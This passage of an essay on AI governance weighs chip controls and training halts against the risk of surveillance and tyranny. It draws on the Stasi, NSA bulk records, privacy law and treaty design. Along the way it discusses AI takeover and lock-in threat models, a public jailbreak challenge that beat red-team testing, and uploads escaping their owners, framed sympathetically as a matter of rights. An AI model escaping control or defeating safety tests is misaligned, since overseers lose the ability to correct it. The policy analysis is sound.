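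The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 people, with a range of 12 to 103. Lichter and colleagues estimate that an extra 14 informers per 10,000 reduced people's trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation in surveys from 2003 and 2008, a small shift that would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile. The same increase lowered income by €84 a month and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People from heavily monitored counties were also less interested in politics and less likely to start a business. Lichter and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version with the same main conclusions in 2021.

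The method works only if neighbouring districts did not differ in other ways that still mattered after reunification. Historians think some districts had more informers because they had important industries or a stronger opposition, and either could have had lasting effects. The economists control for differences in industry, pre-war voting and the strength of a 1953 uprising, and their estimates grow when they make the comparison stricter. This makes it less likely that an unmeasured difference explains the results, but does not rule it out.

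Comparing counties by their number of informers also cannot separate the effect of spying from the effect of the punishments that followed, since the number of informers is a measure of everything the Stasi did. And because every county had informers, the comparison misses any harm that affected the whole country equally.

The study is only loosely relevant to machines that count chips, because counting chips doesn't involve anyone posing as a friend. It is more relevant to rules that depend on people reporting each other, as the MIRI draft's rules partly do. A researcher who openly reports a forbidden training run to a regulator is very different from an informer who reports a friend's jokes. But if the authority secretly recruited informers inside laboratories, researchers might stop trusting their colleagues and stop telling them about safety problems.

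### How systems acquire new purposes

Democracies also misuse surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, following each from the original idea to its current use. The American system reads licence plates, and the British one recognises faces from police vans.

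Researchers found that many of the same features help authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between political systems. Governments used administrative data for policing and political punishment, rules were too weak to deter misuse, and staff did not properly carry out the human checks meant to prevent mistakes. When several organisations shared a system, it was hard to hold any of them responsible.

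Sania and colleagues studied only six systems, which they chose partly because enough public information about them was available. The cases show how function creep and misuse can happen, but not how often they do.

Function creep can happen without bad intentions. Once a government has paid for the cameras and the database, using them for a second purpose costs little. An agency that could never have justified building the system to catch benefit cheats can easily justify searching an existing one for them. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested that enforcement against AI might use surveillance networks built for other reasons, which could itself be function creep. Voters who accept a surveillance system because of an extreme danger therefore have to consider what governments will do with it later.

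### Bulk telephone records

A surveillance programme can also intrude on millions of people while providing little security. One of the NSA programmes that Snowden exposed collected nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the chairman of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency, explained how the programme worked.

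An official first had to decide that there were reasonable grounds to link a telephone number to terrorism. Analysts could then look up everyone in contact with that number, everyone in contact with those people, and everyone in contact with that second group. If each telephone had been in contact with 100 others and the groups did not overlap, a single search would have reached about a million people.

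The Board found no significant intentional misuse. The NSA had broken some of the court's rules, but Medine attributed this to the programme's size and complexity. The Board also could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A month earlier, a review group appointed by President Obama had concluded that investigators could readily have obtained the useful information with ordinary, targeted orders.

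Ball, who reported on the Snowden documents for the Guardian, recalls that the NSA's one success story was catching an $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabaab (*We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, 2026).

A majority of the Board concluded that the law did not authorise the programme and recommended ending it. A year later, the government had not done so, according to the digital rights group EFF.

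The intelligence agencies replied that foiled plots are too narrow a measure of success. Call records can also show that a foreign plotter has no contacts in the United States, which lets investigators focus elsewhere. Two of the Board's five members opposed ending the programme. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that its value could not depend only on whether it had already stopped an unknown attack.

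This defence is stronger for rare disasters. The programme had operated under court orders for about seven years when the public learned of it. Suppose an attack that only this programme could stop occurs on average once in 50 years. The chance of no such attack in seven years is 0.98 to the power of 7, or about 87 per cent, so even an excellent programme would probably have stopped none. Unfortunately, an AI inspectorate would be in the same position whether it was excellent or useless.

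An authority could get better evidence by staging harmless violations without warning its inspectors, then measuring how many they found and whether a less intrusive search would have found them too. If bulk collection added nothing in these tests, the rarity of real attacks would be a poor reason to keep it.

The NSA's failure is also weaker evidence against bulk collection now than it was in 2014. Ball points out that the agency collected far more than it could analyse, and that AI can now do much of the analysis. A future programme might therefore be more useful, but it would be more dangerous to the people in its records.

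### The protection that high costs gave

Analysts' limited time had protected people whose records the NSA held, although no law had been written for that purpose. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) argues that society relies on many such obstacles. Laws, market prices, social norms, and physical and technical difficulty all restrain people from invading each other's privacy. Some difficulties are deliberate, such as a fence. Others just happen to exist, and Surden calls these latent structural constraints.

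One of his examples is a closed bag, whose contents people expect to be private because strangers can't see through it from a distance. As long as they can't, nobody needs a law against looking. Similarly, people could be fairly anonymous when it took weeks to find and combine scattered records about them.

Surden builds on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's account of rights, in which one person has a right when others have a duty not to do something to him. If high costs stop others just as reliably, he has something that works much like a right, but he can lose it without any vote if those costs fall. When tracking a suspect for a month became thousands of times cheaper, the police could afford to follow far more people even where the law stayed the same.

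Surden asks legislators to identify the protections that come from the high cost of surveillance before a new technology becomes widespread, then decide which deserve a law. Some may not, because these protections are accidents of technology. Nobody decided that the police should be able to follow only a few suspects, and the same high costs also protected kidnappers. A law can be more precise than the old obstacle, which prevented useful searches along with abusive ones.

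The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Ball interviewed, says individual rights now survive thanks to "the good fortune of incompetence". *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* similarly points out that the privacy commitments of constitutional democracies date from a time of physical searches, paper records and analogue wiretaps.

If AI inspections become cheaper, the law may need to restrict them more tightly. An authority that can afford only 1,000 inspections a year has to choose the most suspicious sites. If the price falls a hundredfold, it can afford 100,000 and no longer has to choose. To preserve the old restraint, a legislature could limit the number of inspections or require the authority to justify each one.

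### Rules that nobody can break

In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, who conducted the Wikipedia study, imagine AI systems that notice every offence and fine the offender immediately. They cite Lao Duan, a Chinese man who was officially blacklisted because he had lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a junction and a large screen displayed his name, face and identity number, with a message calling him untrustworthy.

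Schneier and Penney worry most that surveillance would keep bad rules in place. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana use were once illegal and widely considered immoral. More people gradually came to accept them before the law changed. This could happen only because some people broke the law and others saw that it did little harm. If surveillance prevents this kind of lawbreaking, they argue, social progress becomes impossible.

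The effect of surveillance depends greatly on the chance of detection. Suppose someone smokes marijuana once a week. If the police notice one offence in a thousand, he has about a 59 per cent chance of going undetected for ten years. If they notice one in ten, his chance of going undetected for even one year is about 0.4 per cent. A community of people who openly live differently could survive at the first rate but hardly at the second.

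Reformers have also changed laws through open campaigns, courts and elections, so it is too strong to call reform impossible without lawbreaking. Women won the vote in many countries without first spending decades voting illegally. The argument is more convincing when the main evidence against a rule comes from the lives of people who break it.

Whether AI rules need the same leeway depends on who bears the risk. A marijuana smoker mainly risks his own health, while a developer who trains a forbidden model to prove the ban is unnecessary may endanger everyone. The developer can argue publicly for a higher limit instead, so being able to break a limit on large training runs has little social value, even if the limit is too low.

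A law that treated uploads as their owners' property would make it a crime for an upload to escape. American law once treated slaves this way. Thousands escaped because enforcement was imperfect, and some of them, such as Frederick Douglass, helped persuade others that slavery was wrong. Perfect enforcement could prevent uploads from escaping and arguing for their own freedom.

### The case for complete enforcement

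Imperfect enforcement protects some people more than others. American police arrested Black people for marijuana possession far more often than white people, although both groups used it at similar rates. A police officer chooses which drivers to stop and which to let off with a warning, while a speed camera measures every car that passes. People without money or connections might gain the most from a system that treated everyone alike.

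Strict enforcement might also help get rid of bad laws. Ulysses S. Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get them repealed. If every senator's son who smoked marijuana were fined, the Senate might soon reconsider the law. This works only where the people who suffer from a law can get it changed and officials cannot exempt their friends.

Automation also leaves some discretion in place, because someone has to decide where to put the cameras, which rules to enforce and whose alerts to ignore. Sania and colleagues found systems that used protected characteristics to pick out members of vulnerable groups, and such a system can treat people unfairly even when it is consistent.

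Another strong argument for surveillance is that crime and war destroy liberty too. A murder victim loses all his freedom, and his neighbours may be afraid to go out at night. Governments also tend to take new powers after an attack. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA began collecting American telephone records in bulk, acting on the president's authority alone until a court first approved the programme in 2006. A country that accepts some monitoring in advance might therefore stay freer than one that waits for a disaster.

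Schneier and Penney show that complete enforcement does harm even when the authorities are honest. They do not establish that this harm always outweighs the benefit, and they do not calculate how much harm would go unprevented without AI surveillance.

### Data centres and people

Most of these harms come from monitoring people. If inspectors enforce a limit on training runs by counting chips, the counts cannot be used to fine anyone for jaywalking or smoking marijuana. They also give people little reason to censor themselves, because they contain no information about anyone's opinions.

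If inspectors start reading what passes through the chips, customers might stop asking a chatbot about an illness or a political group because an AI inspector could see the conversation. Engineers might also stop writing down their doubts about a model's safety, so the inspector would lose some of the most useful evidence.

Enforcement powers can be misused or extended to other purposes even if inspectors only visit data centres. An official might sell trade secrets. Companies that rent out computing power may have to identify their customers, and the police could later use the list for unrelated investigations. If a government could switch off chips remotely, it could silence a newspaper or opposition party that depended on them.

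An authority can reduce these dangers by collecting information that is useless for other purposes. For example, a count of the chips in a building reveals little about anything else, no matter who holds it later. A promise to use customers' messages only for AI safety is weaker protection, because a future government can change the law and search the messages it already has.

Restrictions on research bring back the harms of monitoring people, even if the authority leaves ordinary households alone. Officials would have to watch scientists to enforce the restrictions, and some scientists would then avoid lawful questions. The MIRI draft's research limits would therefore probably do more damage to a free society than its chip register. But as algorithms improve, the register might not be enough without those limits.

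## Weighing the risk of catastrophe against the risk of tyranny

A government that adds research limits to a chip register makes a catastrophe less likely but gains more power over people. To judge whether the exchange is worthwhile, it has to compare two risks that move in opposite directions. Economists usually multiply the chance of each bad outcome by the harm it would do. In an example the economist Bryan Caplan gives on Econlib (2008), seven billion people each face a one-in-a-million chance of death and a life is worth $10 million, so the expected cost is $70 billion. The same arithmetic can compare catastrophe with tyranny, meaning rule without consent by a government that its subjects cannot peacefully remove, but the numbers are much harder to find.

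### The comparison as a formula

An enforcement measure is worth taking if

ΔC × H_C > ΔT × H_T + K

ΔC is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe, and H_C is the harm a catastrophe would do. ΔT is the rise in the probability of tyranny, and H_T is the harm tyranny would do. K is the ordinary burdens, such as inspectors' salaries, delayed research and the privacy people lose even if nobody abuses the system.

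Suppose a measure cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent but raises the risk of tyranny from 2 to 5 per cent, and that either disaster counts as 100 units of harm. The measure then prevents 4 units of expected harm and adds 3, so it is worth taking if its other drawbacks amount to less than 1 unit.

Now suppose the measure works only half as well because inspectors miss more of the forbidden projects. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent instead of 6, which prevents 2 units of harm. The risk of tyranny still rises to 5 per cent, because the authority has the same powers however many violations it finds. The measure now does more harm than good, even if it costs nothing to run.

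The answer also depends on how bad tyranny would be compared with catastrophe. The table shows the net benefit in units, before ordinary costs.

| Harm of tyranny | Measure works as planned | Measure works half as well |
|---|---|---|
| Half that of catastrophe | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| The same | +1 | −1 |
| Twice that of catastrophe | −2 | −4 |

A unit is 1 per cent of the harm of a catastrophe, so its size depends on the catastrophe. If all eight billion people died, a unit at Caplan's price would be $800 trillion, several years of the world's economic output, and inspectors' salaries would be negligible by comparison. If ten million people died, the smallest number that Sotala and Yampolskiy call catastrophic, a unit would be $1 trillion, which is less than Bostrom's panopticon would cost each year. It would also be odd to treat a worldwide tyranny as no worse than ten million deaths, since Mao's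 government caused more than that in China alone. The most oppressive measures therefore make sense only against the very largest catastrophes.

### A small yearly risk adds up

An enforcement authority may start with honest leaders and lose them later. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone captures it, meaning that he uses its powers to stay in office. The chance of this happening within 20 years is then 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent.

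| Yearly chance of capture | Within 5 years | Within 7 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 7% | 18% | 39% |
| 3% | 14% | 19% | 46% | 78% |

In the earlier example, the risk of tyranny rose by 3 percentage points. At 1 per cent a year, the risk from the authority would reach that figure in about three years. A person who thinks the measure is worthwhile for three years may therefore oppose keeping it for twenty without contradiction, unless the protection against catastrophe also keeps growing.

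Nobody knows the real yearly chance, and it probably isn't constant. It might be low while the people who designed the safeguards are still in charge, then rise during a war or an economic crisis.

### Why a tyranny might never end

In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, Caplan considers whether future tyrannies would end, as past ones did. In excerpts he posted on Econlib (2005), he writes that the best thing one can say about totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly all of life, is that they didn't last long. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

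Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Two of his three examples softened after a leader died, so he thinks that to last, a regime must produce successors who believe in it. That is hard while freer countries exist. If the regime isolates its future leaders, it falls behind its rivals, and if it lets them learn from abroad, some will lose faith. He concludes that the main technological danger is anything that solves the succession problem, and the main political danger is movement towards world government, which would remove the rivals.

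One reader of the post disagreed, arguing that a carefully designed world federation would be harder to subvert because a would-be dictator would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse. Another reader replied that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their citizens had nowhere else to go.

AI could keep a ruler's goals in force after he dies and so create lock-in, a political order so well enforced that nobody can end it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of goals and enforce them for millions of years or longer. Human heirs interpret a dead ruler's wishes differently, but a computer can store the same goals in many places, compare the copies and repair any that have changed. If the regime had AI systems that reliably pursued those goals,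 it could staff its army and police with them, and once it had no rival of similar strength, little could remove it.

Their claim that this is possible does not imply that anyone will do it. Doing it would require AI systems that reliably follow instructions, which nobody can yet build. An authority that honestly enforced a ban on advanced AI would not have such systems. The danger is that the leaders of an enforcing authority could exempt themselves from the ban, since they would already control the chips and know which researchers could help.

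Estimates of the chance of permanent tyranny are rough. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more, which is about 0.5 per cent a century if spread evenly. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk below 1 per cent, and warns that totalitarians could capture institutions built to monitor other global dangers.

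The comparison depends heavily on whether a tyranny would be temporary or permanent. The worked example counted every tyranny as 100 units of harm. If only one in ten is permanent and does that much harm, while the rest do 5 units each, the extra 3 percentage points of risk add about 0.4 units of expected harm. The measure is then worthwhile even if it works half as well as planned.

### Posner's case for giving up liberties

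Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, defended this sort of calculation in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He considered asteroid impacts, bioterrorism, climate change and the possibility of a particle accelerator starting a disastrous chain reaction. According to *The Big One* (Parson 2007), Posner thought that all four deserved more attention and that cost-benefit analysis was a useful way to assess them.

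Posner treated rights the same way. A hostile review in Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, quotes his view that civil liberties are "the point of balance between security and liberty, with neither entitled to priority". On this view, the government may restrict more as the danger grows. The review also reports that Posner admitted nobody knew how likely a catastrophic terrorist attack was, but thought people might have to "learn to live with" comprehensive surveillance. According to the legal scholar Harcourt, Posner defended warrantless NSA surveillance, coercive interrogation including torture, and criminal penalties for publishing classified national security information in a later book.

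Posner is right that even a small chance of an enormous harm can justify large sacrifices, but the same reasoning applies to a small chance of permanent tyranny. An analyst who counts a one-in-a-thousand risk of a terrible pandemic must also count a one-in-a-thousand risk of a terrible government. Even if he can't estimate either risk, he can work out how much a measure must reduce one to justify increasing the other. If it raises the risk of an equally bad tyranny by 3 percentage points, it has to lower the risk of catastrophe by more than 3 points, and he can ask its supporters why they expect it to.

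The reviewer's own objection is that politics would corrupt the analysis. This is a serious practical problem, because the officials who know most about a threat often work for the agency that would get the new powers. But a legislature that refuses to estimate the risks still has to vote, and the objection doesn't help it decide how.

Posner accused civil libertarians of refusing to accept that any emergency could justify less liberty. A post on TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, replies that most of them are not so absolute and also weigh harms and benefits. But they think Posner overestimates the danger and that particular programmes do too little to reduce it. On this account, the two sides could use the same formula and disagree only about the estimates that go into it.

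### Who gains and who pays

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has deeper doubts about balancing liberty against security, and *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* discusses his warning against talk of "striking a new balance" between them. In the 2003 article containing that warning, Waldron notes that some people regard rights as limits on what a government may do to individuals for the general good. On that view, a net benefit to society is no reason to override them. He also points out that a government gains power when it takes away liberty, and may use that power to make people less safe.

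The formula can account for this last objection, because ΔT measures harm from an abusive government, but not for the objection about rights. Someone who thinks torture is always wrong will not change her mind because more lives are at stake, though many people who hold such views make an exception for the survival of humanity.

Waldron also asks who gains and who loses. After a terrorist attack, a majority may make itself more secure by restricting the liberty of a minority. Adding up the total gains and losses doesn't show who gained and who lost.

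Suppose that a measure reduces everyone's yearly chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in 10,000, which saves an average of 800,000 lives a year in a world of eight billion people. To enforce it, the authority watches 100,000 AI researchers and wrongly imprisons 100 of them each year. Although the measure saves far more people than it wrongly imprisons, each researcher faces a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of wrongful imprisonment in return for a one-in-10,000 lower chance of death, and may reasonably think this a bad bargain. The authority could make it fairer by compensating researchers and giving them stronger legal protection than the general public.

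Unequal burdens are easier to defend when the danger is extinction, because the people who bear them at least share in the benefit. Future generations complicate this argument because they have the most to gain from survival and the most to lose from a permanent tyranny, and nobody can ask them which they would rather risk.

*How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* also questions the metaphor of balancing liberty against safety, but for a different reason than Waldron's. In social contract theory, people form a state mainly for their own safety, and nobody can enjoy liberty without being safe. Safety is therefore a condition of liberty and cannot be weighed against it. This argument supports strong measures against extinction, but it also counts against a government that makes itself the main threat to its citizens' safety, because they would have no reason to agree to that contract.

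The word "security" is ambiguous. Waldron (2012), in *Safety and Security*, examines what it would have to mean before anyone could trade security against liberty. The same problem arises with AI, where a chip control might protect people from runaway AI or might only protect one country's military lead. If legislators justify the control by the danger of a catastrophe, the only benefit they should count is its effect on that danger.

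### Would chip controls add more danger than they remove?

Schneider-Joseph, writing as thedavidsj, argues that slowing AI down reduces the total risk only if the means of doing so are safe. He is objecting to the common claim that humanity can either accept the present pace of AI and a large risk of extinction, or slow down and merely wait a little longer for the benefits. He thinks supporters of strict controls are adding bullets to the revolver in a game of Russian roulette, though they believe they are removing them.

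The worked example assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 2% chance of tyranny, with no overlap. The measure lowers the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by three, so the total risk falls from 12% to 11%. If it is only half as effective against catastrophe but adds the same risk of tyranny, the total rises to 13%.

Schneider-Joseph gives two reasons to expect that the controls would add a large risk of tyranny. First, whoever ran them would have great power, because the controls would have to be severe and so much depends on computing. Second, democracy is weakening in many countries, which makes it more likely that politicians would use this power to stay in office. He adds that a permanent authoritarian society could plausibly be worse than no future at all, because it might contain vast suffering. If he is right, the bottom row of the table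 of harms applies, and even a measure that works as planned does more harm than good.

He offers no figures for his view that the added risk is probably the greater one. His experience with chips makes him a good judge of whether controls can spare ordinary users, but less so of how likely politicians are to capture an inspectorate. His argument also depends on how severe the controls are, as he accepts. A location check gives an official much less power than a switch that can turn off a country's chips, so the check may remove more danger than it adds even if the switch does not.

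In 2023 people on an online forum about AI safety argued over whether the proposals amounted to global surveillance. One side said that nobody was proposing a global surveillance state. It argued that inspectors could monitor only data centres, and that Shavit's method for checking training runs suggested they could do so without exposing private data. A critic answered that an AI policy specialist had just written that any plausible solution for a world with AGI would involve either global surveillance or centralised power, so the suspicion was not absurd.

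The critic also pointed out that Shavit had described his method as a set of open problems, which researchers might fail to solve. If developers learned to train models over ordinary internet connections, inspectors would have to look beyond data centres. And a government might choose a system that doesn't protect privacy over one that does. People should therefore judge the proposals by the system a government would build, not the best one engineers can imagine.

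Beyond privacy, his last worry was that if AI systems come to do most of the important thinking, a government that decides which of them may exist will control something close to the means of thought. It might use rules against dangerous systems to ban those whose answers contradicted its views. He accepted that the enforcement machinery might still be necessary, but wanted its supporters to admit this risk.

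Critics exaggerate when they call a count of chips mass surveillance. But supporters who promise that monitoring will stop at the data centre are predicting how technology and governments will develop over decades. In the formula, the first point lowers ΔT for the measure as designed, while the second raises ΔT for what the measure may become.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the danger requires such powers. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over a long period. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to use them are separate stages that each take time, so they expect the largest effects to take decades and people to remain in control. They reject a fast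 takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent concept.

"AI as Normal Technology" proposes resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, meaning that society should become better able to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital that can work without its computers is more resilient to a cyberattack, whoever or whatever carries it out. The paper also calls on governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty about AI. It argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, whose likely harms include inequality.

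Resilience can be the better choice even if it prevents fewer catastrophes. Suppose it cuts the risk from 10 to 8.5 per cent and gives nobody new powers. It prevents 1.5 units of harm, while the restriction in the worked example has a net benefit of only 1. Adding the restriction to resilience brings little further benefit. If the restriction again removes 40 per cent of the remaining risk, it prevents another 3.4 units of harm but still adds 3 through tyranny, leaving a net benefit of only 0.4.

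The essay is less useful for judging unlikely outcomes, because Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and do not attach probabilities to others. A person could agree that AI will probably be a normal technology and still support precautions against a 10 per cent chance that it won't be. Resilience also helps only if a catastrophe leaves survivors who can recover.

This is the main disagreement with Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who drafted the treaty. They think superintelligence could defeat any defence people prepared, so humanity would get no second attempt. On that view, resilience hardly reduces the risk, and the danger outweighs the harm of even a long and intrusive halt. Scher and colleagues also expect controls to become more intrusive the longer governments wait. If so, starting early may also carry less risk of tyranny.

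Supporters of a halt can also argue that uncontrolled AI could itself lead to tyranny, a possibility the worked example leaves out. A company or government that built superintelligence first might use it to overpower everyone else, and a frightened population might hand power to a dictator after a disaster. Controls that made either less likely would lower the risk of tyranny in one way while raising it in another. The overall risk could even fall, in which case only the ordinary costs would count against the controls. Whether it would fall depends on who would run the controls and who would win the race without them.

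### The estimates that decide the answer

Much of the dispute is over how likely a catastrophe would be without the measure. The table applies the worked example to several estimates that New Humanist has collected. It again assumes that the measure removes 40 per cent of the risk of catastrophe and adds 3 percentage points to the risk of an equally harmful tyranny.

| Source of estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Harm prevented, in units | Net benefit |
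|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Well below 1% | Under 0.4 | Below −2.6 |
| Median of AI experts in a 2023 survey | 5% | 2 | −1 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | 4 | +1 |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | 4 to 10 | +1 to +7 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI | Near certainty | About 40 | About +37 |

The estimates are not strictly comparable. The survey asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years if someone builds superintelligence. Hinton's figure covers 30 years without strong regulation, and Amodei's refers to something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Still, the answer reverses at 7.5 per cent, which is in the middle of the range that informed people defend, so LeCun and Yudkowsky could reach opposite conclusions even if they disagreed only about the probability of catastrophe.

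Caplan's opposition to world government partly reflects his low estimate of the risk of catastrophe. In 2008 he wrote that nuclear war was the only one of the book's threats that gave him pause, and he doubted that AI or the others endangered his life more than flying did. A reader replied that he thought death from AI was orders of magnitude more likely than death in a plane crash. Caplan also draws the lesson from history that moderation and inaction are underrated, citing poor countries that grew rich gradually without a "total war" on poverty. That lesson is more persuasive for problems that a country can survive and correct later.

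The second disputed number is the share of the risk that a measure removes. Schneider-Joseph and the MIRI researchers could both accept a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and still disagree about strict controls if one expected them to stop most dangerous projects and the other expected hidden clusters to escape detection. This number is easier to estimate better than the first, because an authority can test its inspectors with staged violations.

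Tests cannot settle how likely capture is, but institutions can change that likelihood. Capture should be less likely if several countries share control, inspectors cannot switch off chips and the records are useless for finding political opponents. How long a captured regime would last depends on whether rivals survive abroad and its rulers have reliable AI. Someone who expects a tyranny to collapse in 50 years will accept more risk of it than someone who expects it to last for ever.

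The remaining disagreement is about values, and no experiment can establish whether permanent tyranny is better or worse than extinction. People who think any life is better than none will usually fear extinction more, while others will agree with Schneider-Joseph. The question matters less for measures that create little risk of permanent tyranny, which is a reason to try those first.

### How a restriction ends

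The length of a restriction affects both risks. Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that each year of safety research during a halt removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The first year removes 2 percentage points, the fourth about 1.0 and the fifth about 0.8. If the chance of capture is 1 per cent a year and tyranny is as bad as catastrophe, governments should end the halt after about four years, because a fifth year would add more risk than it removed. If the chance of capture is 0.1 per cent a year, they should continue the halt for about fourteen years.

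If researchers make no progress during a halt, it only postpones the catastrophe while the risk of capture grows. A halt therefore needs a research programme as well as inspectors, although the extra years are still worth something to the people who live through them.

Governments cannot know these rates in advance, so they need a way to decide when to stop. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap the computing power used for training. They could end the agreement gradually by raising the cap whenever they met a "relaxation condition". Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set conditions for ending once it had succeeded. Most only specify how a dissatisfied member can leave.

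A good condition should accurately reflect whether AI has become safe enough. Governments should also be able to verify it, and it should leave them enough sovereignty that they are willing to sign. Finke grades the main options as follows.

| When the limit is relaxed | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, unless everyone agrees | Medium | High | Low |
| On a fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
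| When extraordinary events lead a state to withdraw | Low | Low | High |
| After a period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| When a global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| When preparations for advanced AI are good enough | High | Medium | Medium |

Every option has a weakness. A fixed date is easy to verify, but AI may still be dangerous on that date, and developers can prepare in advance to rush ahead once it passes. A period without incidents proves little, because the systems that governments allow under the cap may be much safer than the ones they would allow next. Someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could also deliberately cause an incident. A global project might become more powerful than its members, which is a version of Caplan's fear.

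The condition that best reflects the danger is also hard to define. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. Nobody succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. A treaty body that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

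Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice of conditions. The agreement would last five years, and members would start by setting up an organisation to propose conditions covering runaway AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If they could not agree on its proposals after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If the yearly chance of capture is 1 per cent, the risk is about 5 per cent over five years and about 7 per cent over seven. It would be higher over the halt that Scher and colleagues envisage, which might last for decades. The drawback of the shorter term is that disagreement alone might force governments to lift the cap while AI is still dangerous.

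A member could also withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because a country outside the agreement might suddenly begin to catch up, and the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, which gives other members more time to react but makes the treaty harder to leave.

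Withdrawal clauses have a mixed history. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying the treaty kept it from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members do not recognise the withdrawal. Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI.

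New Humanist notes that the European Union's AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no hard sunset clauses. A law stays in force after a review unless someone changes it, whereas a sunset clause makes it expire unless legislators vote to renew it. People who want to keep the powers then have to win support for them again.

An expiry date protects people only while someone can still enforce it. A ruler who has captured the authority will renew its powers or ignore the date, and the registers and switches will still work after the treaty has ended. Finke mentions proposals in which the members jointly hold the keys to each other's AI hardware, so that any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. A dictator who took over one country might then need foreign consent to use its largest clusters, but he would also be able to shut down every other member's.

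## How democratic law and politics set the limits

Courts and parliaments have to make officials obey an expiry date, and they also decide beforehand what an inspector may look at. Judges in the United States and Europe have ruled for decades on searches of workplaces, telephone records and private messages, and their tests will apply to AI inspections even where no legislation mentions AI.

### An inspector asks for the logs

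Suppose a government inspector suspects that a customer of a private data centre is carrying out a forbidden training run, and asks the operator for its logs. Some logs show only how many chips ran and for how long. Others show who the customers are and what they paid. The most sensitive contain what customers typed into a chatbot, or the code and data they uploaded. Her legal position depends on which logs she wants and on whether the operator or a customer objects.

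In the United States the main limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has held that the government searches someone when it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, explains that two rulings from the 1970s left a large gap in this protection. Under the resulting third-party doctrine, people generally cannot expect privacy in information they have voluntarily given to a company, such as a bank's record of their payments. So a customer could not object if the operator gave the inspector his name and his bills.

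The Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used. Such records exist for nearly everyone, since people can hardly live without a phone, and police can use them to trace the past movements of someone nobody suspected at the time. The Court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements as a whole.

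The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. Google recorded each phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The government argued that obtaining data for such a short period did not count as a search, and that the suspect had chosen to share the data. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid. Fritze (2026) reports in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* that Justice Alito complained in dissent that nothing in the opinion would affect the outcome of the case.

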